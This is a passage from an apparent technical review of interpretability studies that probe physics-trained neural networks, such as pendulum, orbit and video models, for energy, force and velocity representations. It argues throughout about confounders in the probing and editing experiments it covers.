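One network in Modgil's experiments had two routes to the output. A probe could read the balance between large and small eddies from one route with an R² of 0.95, but editing that route did not change the balance in the predicted flow, probably because the other route supplied it too. Modgil then built a version that added noise to the second route's copy of this information. Editing the first route changed the balance in three of five new training runs with the noise, and in none of the three runs without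 it.

*Physics Steering* (2025) describes directions obtained by subtracting a large physics model's average activations in one physical regime from those in a contrasting one. Adding such a direction changed the vorticity, diffusion or speed of the predicted flow. But each direction contains everything that differed between the two regimes, so a successful edit does not show which of those quantities the direction represents.

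### Linear momentum and the asinh test

Liao and Cao found a large next-state τ for linear momentum, but they do not count it as evidence that the network uses momentum. The total momentum of two bodies is a weighted sum of their velocities, which are among the network's outputs. Any edit that changes this sum must therefore change the output, whether or not the network uses momentum for its prediction. Liao and Cao call such a quantity output-entangled. Energy depends on the squares of the velocities, so its effects can cancel, unlike those of momentum.

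Liao and Cao compared kinetic energy in Poseidon with the integral of u, a plain sum over the predicted field. At the bottleneck, both had a τ of 0.06. At a decoder layer near the output, τ was 0.36 for the integral and −0.04 for kinetic energy. Probes could read both quantities at that layer. Liao and Cao attribute the difference between layers to the nonlinear decoder between the bottleneck and the output. Information bypassing the bottleneck would have the same effect.

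The reported values for the two-body system are inconsistent. One is −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation. Elsewhere, Liao and Cao give −0.69 for the same system and −0.71 for the two bodies and the wave together. A slope can be below −1, so −1.02 may be a slope reported in the wrong place. The minus sign is also odd, because a donor with more momentum should increase the readout if the readout is the sum of the predicted velocities. Liao and Cao say only that the algebra can make τ negative, without deriving the sign.

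To show that the algebra of the output matters, one paper trained a head to output asinh(P), where P is momentum and asinh(P) grows more slowly than P at large values. It reports a τ of +0.60 and argues that only the algebra changed, so the network now uses momentum.

The test also changes the training target. The original network had to predict positions and velocities, while the new head had to output a function of momentum, so it is another head trained on the conserved quantity. Asinh does little to remove the linear relation. If P is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a straight line in P explains 99.9 percent of the variance of asinh(P), and between −3 and 3 it still explains 98.7 percent. By Liao and Cao's definition, which counts approximately linear relations, the momentum would still be entangled with the output. A fairer test would train a network to predict the asinh of each velocity.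 The task would still be next-state prediction, but momentum would no longer be a plain sum of the outputs.

### Heads trained to output energy

A head trained to output energy will respond to edits along the energy direction almost by construction. A linear head is trained on the same regression problem as the probe and ends up with similar weights, so moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the head's output in proportion. A τ of 0.97 is about what one would expect, and the low τ of 0.31 for the electrical circuit is more surprising.

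Liao and Cao anticipate the objection that their two results merely describe one representation in two ways. They reply that both tests use the same probe, activations and edit, so the difference must come from the readout. This is a fair reply, and it makes the head a useful positive control, because the head's response shows that the edit changes energy information another network can read. But the original network is frozen throughout, so the head's response cannot show that the original network would have used energy if it had been trained for a different objective. Only the wave comparison addresses that, because its networks were trained separately.

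The positive values are also unstable. Under what Liao and Cao call a conservative estimator, the pendulum's τ falls from 0.97 to 0.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.28. They say the statistics are meant to establish only the sign and the significance. The p-value of 0.0033 is the smallest that their 300 shuffles can produce, so the effect seems reliably positive, but its size seems uncertain. In their test of network width, τ rises to 0.70 with 16 activations and falls to 0.19 with 64, while the probe's R² stays at 0.98. They attribute the fall to redundant copies of energy in wider layers.

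### The twelve-model experiment

Finally, Liao and Cao argue that the swap predicts which models will fail on unfamiliar data. They used twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut, and a probe decoded the relevant quantity from every model with an R² of 1.00. For each model they calculated the deployment gap, the τ for the trained head minus the τ for the next-state readout. Six models had gaps of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14 on data where the shortcut no longer worked. The other six had gaps of about 0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Across all twelve, the gap and the accuracy correlated at 0.97.

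Because the models form two tight clusters, a correlation near 1 shows little more than that the clusters differ on both measures. It does not show that a model with a gap of 0.3 would do better than one with a gap of 0.2. The separation is unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of putting the six successful models on top. The result therefore supports the claim that the swap can detect reliance on this shortcut and the probe's R² cannot.

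Liao and Cao do not describe the task, the decoded quantity or how they trained the two groups. If they used training data to make one group rely on the shortcut, the gap may only reflect a difference that they built in. They acknowledge that they demonstrated the benefit on a controlled shortcut task, and they leave extending it to large models for later work. The experiment gives no direct evidence about whether the pendulum network or Poseidon uses energy.

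### Scalars trained to stay constant

Instead of choosing energy as the target and fitting a probe, a researcher can train a network to find a conserved quantity by itself. Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, tried this in a course project on three simulated systems: a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Gravity was 9.81 throughout, the spring's stiffness was 10, and all masses were 1. Their network takes a state s and outputs one number f(s). It trains on the loss

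L = mean of (f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ))² + λ max(0, ε − Var f(s₀))

The first term penalises changes from one step to the next. The second penalises a network that outputs nearly the same number for every trajectory. In some versions, Bukowski and colleagues added a term that pulls f towards the true energy at the start of each trajectory. The table gives the squared correlation between f and energy, which ignores differences in scale and offset.

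| Model | Projectile | Pendulum | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy only | 0.711 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Constancy and energy labels | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Polynomial, with energy labels | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.956 |
| Speed term plus position term, with energy labels | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Without energy labels, the network did not find energy in the pendulum or the spring. Constancy cannot single out energy, because when energy is constant along a trajectory, so is any function of it, such as its square or logarithm. For a fixed spring, amplitude is one such function. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) describes a related difficulty, in which networks trained to find further conserved quantities may learn functions of the one already found. The method in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning* (2021) also trains for low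 variation within each trajectory while avoiding a constant output, so it does not determine which of these functions the network learns. For the projectile, the network could also learn horizontal velocity, which is constant too but need not determine the energy.

Varying the physical parameters separates energy from amplitude in a probe set, but it makes this problem worse. If the mass differs between trajectories and the network receives it as an input, the network can output the mass. The mass is constant along each trajectory and differs between trajectories, so this output satisfies both terms of the loss perfectly.

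The near-zero scores for the spring and pendulum could mean that the network learned a function that rises and then falls with energy, but they could also mean that it learned a scalar that is not conserved at all. For example, the spring's position changes so little in a step of 0.005 time units that a network outputting it would incur a constancy penalty of only about 0.00025 times its variance. Position is also uncorrelated with energy if the block is equally often on either side of equilibrium. Bukowski and colleagues do not report how much the unlabelled scalar varied over a whole trajectory, so their results do not show which kind of function the network learned.

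The high scores with energy labels show that the networks can fit energy when the training target includes it. The speed-plus-position model might have learned energy without labels on the pendulum and the spring, because the only functions of energy that can be written as a function of speed plus a function of position are energy itself, rescaled or shifted. Bukowski and colleagues trained it with labels, so they did not test this. The polynomial's score of 0.781 on the pendulum is confounded, because after a short training run the model had mostly learned the squared angular velocity, which is kinetic energy without the potential energy. A longer run with more data raised the score to 0.9998. All these figures come from one training run per condition.

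Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, used a stricter measure of constancy, the variance within trajectories divided by the total variance. A position that swings back and forth would score badly on it. Bao applied the measure to DreamerV3, a video-prediction network trained on pendulum footage without physical labels, and searched for a polynomial of the activations that stays constant and also fits how the network's state changes. The polynomial's correlation with energy was 0.967 to 0.975 in three trained models but ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in six untrained ones, so a high correlation alone is poor evidence of learning.

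In models trained on damped pendulums, whose energy is not conserved, the same search found nothing comparable, and its correlations with energy were below 0.1. This control changes whether energy is conserved while keeping the architecture and the search the same, but it does not separate energy from swing size, which damping also reduces. About 17 percent of the undamped pendulums went over the top and so had no turning angle, but their peak speed still determined their energy.

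Bao also adjusted DreamerV3's activations while it predicted 50 frames without seeing new ones. The energy-like quantity drifted during these predictions, and pushing it back towards its initial value reduced the prediction error by 2.9 to 3.5 percent in all three models. Holding random polynomials constant instead raised the error by a median of 54 percent, although in one model a few of them reduced it more than the energy-like quantity did. Liao and Cao could not have found such a benefit with a single step from a fully known state, because the drift builds up over many steps.

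## Planetary orbits: force, distance and orbit size

In a pendulum of fixed length, energy and swing size determine each other. Orbits around a star of fixed mass are confounded in the same way, but with more quantities, because the planet's distance also determines the force on it. Several studies have looked for gravitational force in transformers trained on orbits and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they varied different masses and some varied none.

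### The star's mass

A planet of mass m moves around a much heavier star of mass M on an ellipse. The semi-major axis a is half the ellipse's longest diameter, and r is the planet's current distance from the star. With G as the gravitational constant, the force F, energy E and period T are

F = GMm/r²
E = −GMm/2a
T = 2π√(a³/GM)

On a circular orbit the speed v also obeys v² = GM/r.

If the star's mass M and the planet's mass m are fixed across simulations, the force depends only on distance, and the energy and period depend only on orbit size. A probe for force magnitude is then also a probe for distance. Varying m changes the force but not the path, since m cancels out of the acceleration, GM/r². A network that receives only positions therefore can't infer m, just as the motion of a block on a spring gives E/m and not E. The experimenter has to vary M to separate force from distance in a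 way that affects the network's input.

Three circular orbits show what this achieves, in units where G = 1. The periods are multiples of orbit A's.

| | Orbit A | Orbit B | Orbit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star's mass | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Distance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Acceleration | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Energy per unit mass | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Speed | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Period (orbit A = 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

A probe for acceleration should give the same value for A and B, while a probe that reads distance will give the same value for B and C. Orbits A and C have equal energy per unit mass but different sizes. Their speeds are also equal, because energy per unit mass on a circular orbit is −v²/2 for any star. Elliptical orbits separate energy from speed, since a planet's speed changes along an ellipse and its energy does not.

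Distance r remains a strong confounder even when the star's mass M varies, because acceleration is proportional to M/r². If M and r vary independently with equal spread on a log scale, distance explains 4/5 of the variance in log acceleration. Amplitude explains the same share of the variance in a spring's log energy when stiffness and amplitude vary in this way.

### Eccentricity and the linear probe

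The eccentricity e measures how elongated an orbit is. The distance runs from a(1 − e) to a(1 + e), so within one orbit 1/r² varies by a factor of

((1 + e)/(1 − e))²

This is 1.22 at e = 0.05 and 16 at e = 0.6.

A linear probe can distinguish the distance r from 1/r² only to the extent that the relationship between them is nonlinear, and on a nearly circular orbit it is almost linear. For frames evenly spaced in time over one orbit, a linear fit in r explains 99.9 percent of the variance of 1/r² at eccentricity e = 0.05, but 75 percent at e = 0.6. A linear probe for 1/r² would therefore look almost perfect on the rounder orbit even if the network stored only distance.

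Mixing orbits of different sizes makes the curvature of 1/r² much easier to detect. For circular orbits spread evenly from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), a straight line in r explains only 6 percent of the variance of 1/r². But if every star has the same mass, the curvature shows only which form of the distance the network stores, such as r or 1/r². The same is true of amplitude and energy in a single spring.

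### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets, with orbit sizes from 0.3 to 42 AU and eccentricities modelled on those of known exoplanets. Star masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and planet masses from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of a solar mass. The simulation left out gravity between planets. The transformer received only the x and y coordinates of each body, sorted into 7,000 bins per axis, at intervals of a week or six months.

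The star's mass varied, so these data separate force from distance, but only slightly. For circular orbits drawn from these ranges, distance alone explains about 90 percent of the variance in log acceleration.

The network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. Copying the previous position explains 99.8 percent of the variance around each orbit's mean, so the R² alone is not very informative. Squared error relative to this copying baseline is a better measure. The network's error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's at one step and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

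Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by fine-tuning it, which meant training all of its weights further on a small labelled dataset, and examining how it generalised. They did this instead of probing frozen activations because, they argue, activations may contain many decodable quantities, while how a network extrapolates from a few examples shows which of them it relies on. In one test they created 100 small tasks whose labels were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network organised around those quantities should give similar answers for similar states. The transformer often did not, and it often gave similar answers for states that were different.

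Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system, using 1 percent of the true forces as labels, but its remaining predictions were poor. Confounding can't explain this failure. They had scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length 1, which removes both masses. Most of the planets also have nearly circular orbits, so the scaled force barely changes in length. A network that represented only the planet's distance and the direction of the Sun could have predicted the forces well.

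The evidence from force magnitudes is harder to interpret. The labels came from 9,000 one-planet systems, plus two time steps from each of 1,000 test systems. Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to the network's predictions and found expressions such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)) instead of Newton's law. As a control, they ran the same search on the predictions of an "oracle", a nearest-neighbour model given the true state, and the search recovered Newton's law every time.

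However, the oracle's state included the planet's mass, and the transformer's input did not. In most of these systems the planet moves its star by less than one coordinate bin, so the planet's mass can hardly be inferred from the input. Given the range of planet masses, a network with exact values for the star's mass and the distance could reach an R² of only about 0.2 for force magnitude. To do better, it would have to memorise something about each test system from its two labelled steps.

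Vafa and colleagues also ran a version that largely avoids this problem. They trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies in such a pair move visibly around their common centre of mass, so their masses can be inferred from the motion. The resulting formula, m₁e^(−r), was still wrong.

They ran symbolic regression on five samples of test points, which they call galaxies, and got a different formula for each. From this they further infer that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample, but the experiment supports this conclusion less well than the previous one. All five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, so the formulas more likely differ because the search becomes unstable when no simple formula fits the predictions.

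### Frozen probes against fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer, froze it, and fitted a linear probe for the force vector at the next time step. They tested the probe on physical parameters outside the training range.

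| Method | Correlation with true force | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1 |
| Small neural network on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Among the most altered neurons there, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, but those with mass did not. The forces the fine-tuned network predicted for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true forces, so they were close to repulsive.

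These results show that a fine-tuned network can fail even though a linear probe finds force-like information in the original network. Changing the weights may not be the cause, because the two methods also used different labels. The frozen probe learned from 10,000 trajectories drawn from the training range, whereas every star in the fine-tuning data had a mass of 1. Fitting the frozen probe on the fine-tuning labels would isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues also chose the layer to probe by its performance on the test sets, which makes the 0.91 slightly optimistic.

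Whether the probe reads force or only distance and direction depends on how the star's mass varied in the tests. Internò and colleagues list the star's mass, the gravitational constant and the initial velocity as examples of parameters they shift, but do not give the ranges for the orbits. They also mention 50 test sets in the text and five "galaxies" in a table.

Suppose the test orbits had star masses spread evenly from 0.5 to 5, as in the data of Vafa and colleagues. A probe that output the direction of the star and 1/r² perfectly, but ignored M, would correlate with the components of the true acceleration at

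mean(M)/√mean(M²) = 2.75/3.04 = 0.90

The reported score is 0.91 ± 0.02. If each test set had its own single star mass M and Internò and colleagues calculated the correlation within each set, ignoring M would not lower the score, because a constant factor doesn't affect a correlation. If they scaled the forces within each orbit, as Vafa and colleagues did for the solar system, M would drop out of the target. The score is therefore compatible with a network that represents only the planet's position.

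The formula they recovered supports the same conclusion. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 0.1/r², which contains no mass, plus a sine term that they treat as noise. A suitable confounder-only baseline would predict the force from the star's direction and 1/r², which a linear probe on raw input cannot compute.

Internò and colleagues also probed fluid simulators for internal energy. The correlation was 0.83 for a layer of turbulent, cooling gas and 0.91 for the outer layers of a red supergiant star, but only about 0.2 for a supernova, which the simulators had predicted poorly. Fine-tuning raised the supernova correlation to 0.71. Internò and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the network learned the task during fine-tuning.

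In the turbulent gas, internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure by definition, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. The raw-input baseline reached only 0.32 because it had to learn a separate weight for every grid cell. The probe on the activations used the same weights in every cell and summed the results. A raw-input baseline built the same way could compute the current energy exactly by giving pressure a weight of 1.5, so the published baseline is too weak.

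The formula recovered for the supergiant was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is radial speed. Internò and colleagues accept the second term as a correction for kinetic energy because it has the right units. But internal energy does not include kinetic energy, so the probe may be using a quantity that varies with its target.

### Context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the original failure to how the transformer received its data. Sorting coordinates into bins gives neighbouring positions unrelated codes, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a coordinate from its code with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's map of space is too coarse to calculate distances, let alone forces.

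They trained their own transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up. Each simulation contained one planet, whose orbit had a semi-major axis between 0.5 and 2 and an eccentricity between 0 and 0.8. They varied the context length (the number of past positions the network can use) and probed for two sets of quantities. The Newtonian set consisted of the force's magnitude and its x and y components. The Keplerian set described the ellipse by its semi-major and semi-minor axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the star towards the orbit's closest point and grows with eccentricity.

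| Context length | Newtonian targets, R² | Keplerian targets, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a network trained with a short context learns to calculate forces, while one trained with a long context learns to fit ellipses. One caption in their appendix has this reversed, which is almost certainly a mistake, because the appendix text and the main figure captions agree with the table.

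They do not report how strongly the two sets of targets correlate, but it can be estimated from the sampling rules. Over complete orbits, the size and shape of the ellipse explain about 25 percent of the variance in force magnitude but none of the variance in the force's components, because the components average to zero over a full orbit. The long-context network's score of about 0.9 for force therefore can't come from the ellipse alone.

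A more likely source is the planet's position. GM was 1 in every simulation, so the latest position determines the force, and its magnitude is 1/r². The last two positions also give the velocity, and position and velocity together determine the ellipse. At a context length of 2, both sets of targets are therefore functions of the same four input numbers. As with the pendulum's two input numbers, a linear probe may be able to read both sets from these numbers, whether or not the network needs them. Liu and colleagues give no scores for untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the 0.999 depends on training.

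A network given only two positions can predict the orbit only because GM is constant. If GM varied, two positions would still give the velocity but not how strongly the star pulls. The network would need a third position to estimate the acceleration and then GM. Repeating the comparison with varied star masses and a short context of three positions would test whether the network represents force or only distance and direction.

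The difference between the two contexts still shows that the same architecture can make different quantities easy to read. The long-context networks also predicted orbits more accurately, so accurate prediction is not evidence that a network calculates forces. But unlike Liao and Cao, who edited the activations in their two-body network, Liu and colleagues made no such edits, so their scores do not establish that either network uses the quantities it encodes.

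### A normalised error of 0.99

The lowest readout scores come from *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, in which Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about 109 million parameters on 100,000 one-planet systems. They drew both masses in each system from the same range, 0.0001 to 0.0101 solar masses, and made the heavier body the star. Orbit sizes ranged from 0.3 to 32 AU. Because the masses varied independently of orbit size, distance alone did not determine acceleration.

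Christou and colleagues fitted linear probes for acceleration to four versions of the frozen network and tested them on 100 held-out systems, at 25 positions each. The normalised errors (mean squared error divided by the mean squared size of the true acceleration) were between 0.987 and 0.994. A probe that always output zero would score 1, so the fitted probes had about 1 percent less squared error than that. Because accelerations around an orbit point in all directions and roughly cancel, this corresponds to an R² of about 0.01.

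Because orbit sizes vary widely, this measure depends mostly on the closest planets. Acceleration falls with the square of distance, so squared acceleration falls with the fourth power. If all orbits were circular and all stars identical, orbits smaller than 1 AU would make up about 2 percent of the systems and contribute 97 percent of the mean squared acceleration. A probe could be accurate for nearly every planet and still score close to 1 because it fails on two or three close ones.

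The direction scores rule out that reading, because they show that the probes failed on distant planets too. They measure the cosine of the angle between predicted and true accelerations and count every position equally. The probes scored only 0.19 to 0.22, where 1 is perfect.

Forecasts became more accurate without these readouts improving. Adding a component for the relative positions and motions of the bodies cut the mean squared position error over 128 steps from 0.203 to 0.063 square AU, but the normalised acceleration error was almost unchanged, at 0.987 without the component and 0.988 with it.

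These failures do not directly contradict the 0.91 that Internò and colleagues reported. Christou and colleagues took all four frozen readouts from networks trained to predict changes in position relative to the star, whereas the earlier network predicted absolute coordinates. The two studies also used different masses, targets and error measures. Running both probes on one network, with the star's mass varied within the test set, would show which of these differences matters.

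Direction scores need their own baseline. A planet on an elongated orbit spends most of its time far from the star, where the direction of the force changes slowly. Over a complete orbit, a fixed arrow pointing in the direction of the force at the farthest point has an average cosine with the true force exactly equal to the eccentricity, so it scores 0.45 at an eccentricity of 0.45. Christou and colleagues ran a similar check on networks trained with force labels. On one orbit with that eccentricity, the networks' predictions scored 0.373, and replacing them with each network's average force raised the score to 0.388.

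The direction score also cannot show whether a network accounts for the star's mass, because a heavier star pulls a planet at a given position harder but in the same direction. In a separate test, Christou and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on a few force labels and then doubled the star's mass without refitting. The best version had a direction score of 0.413, compared with 0.271 for the plain network. They note this limitation and leave it to later work to test whether the predicted force grows with the star's mass.

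## Moving objects in video: speed, displacement and size

A video model receives only pixels, so it has to infer an object's position and speed, whereas the networks that predicted orbits were given coordinates. The camera also adds confounders. Many claims about speed in video models come from clips of one length, shot by one fixed camera, in which speed is proportional to distance travelled.

### What a clip leaves open

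Suppose a camera with focal length f films an object of size S, at distance Z, moving sideways at speed v. In the image,

size = fS/Z and speed = fv/Z

A ball 10 cm wide, 2 metres away and moving at 1 metre per second looks exactly like a ball 20 cm wide, 4 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second. The motion in the image gives only the ratio of the ball's speed to its width, v/S. To recover the speed in metres per second, a model needs a known quantity, such as the size of a familiar object or the acceleration of an object in free fall. *QuantiPhy* (2025), a test of quantitative reasoning about videos, supplies one known size, velocity or acceleration with each clip. *PAVAS* (2025), a system that generates sound for silent video, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions to estimate speed.

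Mass is harder to infer, because two balls that look alike can roll identically and still have different masses. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) notes that absolute mass is not directly observable in video, so it uses features of the object's appearance instead. *PAVAS* uses a vision-language model to estimate mass from appearance and text. Both methods depend on a correlation between appearance and mass, which a probe could also exploit. For example, if every object in a dataset has the same density, a probe for mass can succeed by decoding size. To prevent this, the experimenter has to sample size and mass independently and include collisions, which reveal mass as they do for the springs.

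### Separating speed from displacement

At constant speed, displacement is speed multiplied by time, so clips of different lengths can separate the two.

| | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Clip length (s) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Displacement (m) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A probe for speed should give the same value for clips A and C. A probe that measures displacement gives the same value for A and B, and one that measures clip length gives the same value for B and C.

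Adding a fourth clip, with speed 4 and length 1, completes the design. Displacement alone then predicts speed with a linear R² of 0.47, compared with 1 when all the clips have the same length. To bring this R² to zero, the experimenter can draw speed and displacement independently and solve for the clip length, which has the same drawbacks as solving for a spring's stiffness. Researchers who record from rats on treadmills also have to separate distance from time, which they do by randomising the running speed.

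If a network accepts only a fixed number of frames, the experimenter can separate speed from displacement by keeping a ball still at first and varying when it starts to move. Changing the frame rate does not separate them, because a ball moving half as fast, filmed with twice the time between frames, produces the same images.

### Speed and direction in V-JEPA 2

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed two families of video encoders, networks that turn a clip into activations for other uses. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in the hidden pixels. The researchers froze the encoders and fitted probes at every layer. Most of the probes were linear and used activations averaged over the whole clip.

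Their velocity dataset contains 392 simulated clips of a rolling ball. They varied its direction (eight values), its speed (1 to 7 metres per second) and its starting position, which they drew at random from a square 4 metres wide. Everything else stayed fixed, including the clip length of 16 frames, the ball's radius and mass, the overhead camera, the lighting and the floor. Speed is therefore proportional to both displacement and momentum in this dataset.

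In the networks that showed the pattern, speed was readable from the early layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. In the large version of V-JEPA 2, a linear probe for direction reached an R² of 0.97.

The last frame alone gives some information about speed and direction. Because the balls start near the centre, fast ones usually end farther out. The sampling rules imply that the ball's distance from the centre in that frame explains nearly half the variance of speed, and that its position there explains about 60 percent of the variance of the direction targets, the sine and cosine of the angle.

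Another test largely rules out this explanation for direction. Joseph and colleagues fitted probes on one half of the image and tested them on the other. The probes transferred well only from the emergence zone onwards, so the encoding of direction there does not depend on where the ball is. Joseph and colleagues describe no such test for speed.

The edge of the floor could also reveal a ball's speed. The floor extends 4 metres from the centre, and a ball moving at 7 metres per second travels about 4.4 metres during a clip. About half the fastest balls end beyond the edge, while no ball at 3 metres per second or slower gets that far. An average over the whole image could reflect this change of background, even in an early layer. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), a study of video generators, includes a control that suits this problem. It takes activations from a region that follows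 the mirror image of the object's path, so the region has the right kind of motion but doesn't contain the object. If a probe also works there, it may be using something other than the object itself.

The acceleration dataset has a more serious confounder. Every ball starts at rest and accelerates steadily for the same time T, so its final speed is aT and its displacement is ½aT². Acceleration, final speed, average speed and displacement are therefore all proportional. Joseph and colleagues found that acceleration could be read out as early as velocity, and inferred that the network does not derive it from velocity. But their acceleration probe could have been reading average speed. Varying the starting speed would separate the two. For example, a ball moving steadily at 2 metres per second and a ball accelerating from rest at 4 metres per second squared both travel 2 metres in one second,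 so they have the same average speed but different accelerations.

Joseph and colleagues also tested probes on CLEVRER, a more varied set of videos in which several objects of different shapes and materials collide. The probes again improved at one third of the model's depth, but they were much less accurate, with average R² values of roughly 0.2 or less for each shape and material.

### Physical plausibility

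For a different task, Joseph and colleagues used pairs of videos from the IntPhys test. One video in each pair is physically possible, and in the other an object vanishes, changes shape or breaks off its path. The two differ from a single frame onwards, so colour, size and speed are balanced between possible and impossible videos. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy rose from chance (about 50 percent) to between 85 and 95 percent at the same depth as it did for direction. It peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but the smaller versions did not do so reliably.

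Good performance on matched pairs is strong evidence that appearance is not a confounder. It is weaker evidence that the network represents a principle such as object permanence, because an abrupt change might be enough to identify the impossible video. Probes for detecting shuffled frames improved at the same depth, while probes for counting objects and classifying images did not. This suggests that layers at that depth are sensitive to continuity over time in general.

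### Counting directions with repeated probes

To estimate how many dimensions encode a quantity, Joseph and colleagues repeated the probing:

1. They fitted a linear probe for the quantity.
2. They removed the probe's direction from the activations.
3. They fitted a new probe to what remained, and continued until the score was close to chance.

Each direction probe predicts a sine and a cosine, so it removes two dimensions. In the large V-JEPA 2, the count was between 14 and 136 for direction in most layers, and between 16 and 31 for speed. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not store motion in a few compact variables.

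The exact counts are uncertain. The text gives 136 as the highest value for direction, but the accompanying table lists 400 for each of the last four layers, which looks like a limit on the number of probes. Two descriptions of the method also give different stopping thresholds for direction, an R² of 0.3 in one and 0.1 in the other.

The method can also count directions that encode confounders. After the first speed probe's direction is removed, the next probe can predict speed from displacement, the final position or the edge of the floor. A count of 25 therefore means that 25 directions help to predict speed in this dataset, though some may encode something else. Repeating the count on clips with varied lengths, cameras and backgrounds would show how many directions still help to predict speed.

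Joseph and colleagues then edited the activations to make every clip appear to show motion in one chosen direction, and checked the result with a probe fitted on other clips. Editing with 20 steering probes reduced this probe's average error relative to the chosen direction from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. The edit therefore generalises to a new probe, but a probe reading cannot show that V-JEPA 2 uses direction to predict what happens next.

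### Generated videos and the nearest training example

Before these probing studies, Kang, Yue and colleagues tested what video generators learn by changing the ranges and combinations of their inputs in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They used a two-dimensional simulator in which plain shapes moved according to laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. They report that the models generalised perfectly within the training range and improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, but failed outside the training range.

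The failures followed a pattern that Kang and colleagues call case-based, in which a model imitated the closest training example. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. For example, if a model trained only on balls moving at speeds of 1 and 4 is given a ball moving at 2, inertia requires the ball to continue at 2, but a model that imitates its training examples will shift the speed towards 1 or 4.

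The order also predicts how the model will handle unseen combinations. If all the training balls were either large and slow or small and fast, a large, fast ball would match one group in size and the other in velocity. Since size outranks velocity, the model should tend to slow the ball down. A speed probe tested only on the familiar pairs could not reveal this tendency, because size would predict speed perfectly in those pairs.

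Video generators in 2026 still make errors of this kind. *Principia* (2026) compares pairs of objects in generated videos. In some examples, blocks of different masses travel similar distances when springs push them, and pendulums of different lengths swing with similar periods. Other examples are correct, including one in which a solid cylinder rolls down ahead of a hollow one. These are individual examples, so they do not show how common the errors are.

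### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, found better generalisation in a narrower task. They adapted six pretrained video generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Given the first frame and the motion of the support, the models had to generate 12 seconds of video. The training loss measured only how closely the output matched the example videos and had no term for a law of motion.

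The lamp swings according to

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ

where θ is its angle, u the position of the support, ζ the damping and L an equivalent length that accounts for the distribution of mass. The natural frequency ω is √(g/L). Training covered five lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. The 400 unseen test cases changed one factor at a time, using new earthquakes, new buildings, lengths from 0.70 to 1.76 metres, or objects other than lamps. The best model, Wan, had an average horizontal error of 18.7 mm, which is less than one pixel.

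A model could have a small error without learning the full pendulum equation. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the period hardly depends on amplitude. For large swings, the restoring force is weaker than this approximation predicts, and the period grows by 7.1 percent as the amplitude increases from 10 to 60 degrees. Li and colleagues calculated that the nonlinear correction accounts for only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement in training, mostly in the 1 percent of two-second windows with swings beyond 45 degrees.

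Li and colleagues therefore released the lamp from different angles while keeping the support still. Given a lead-in of two seconds of true motion, five of the six models lengthened the period at large angles. The models could have copied the period from the lead-in, so the researchers replaced the lead-in with an artificial swing whose period did not depend on amplitude. The effect shrank only slightly, which is good evidence that the models had learned the nonlinear behaviour.

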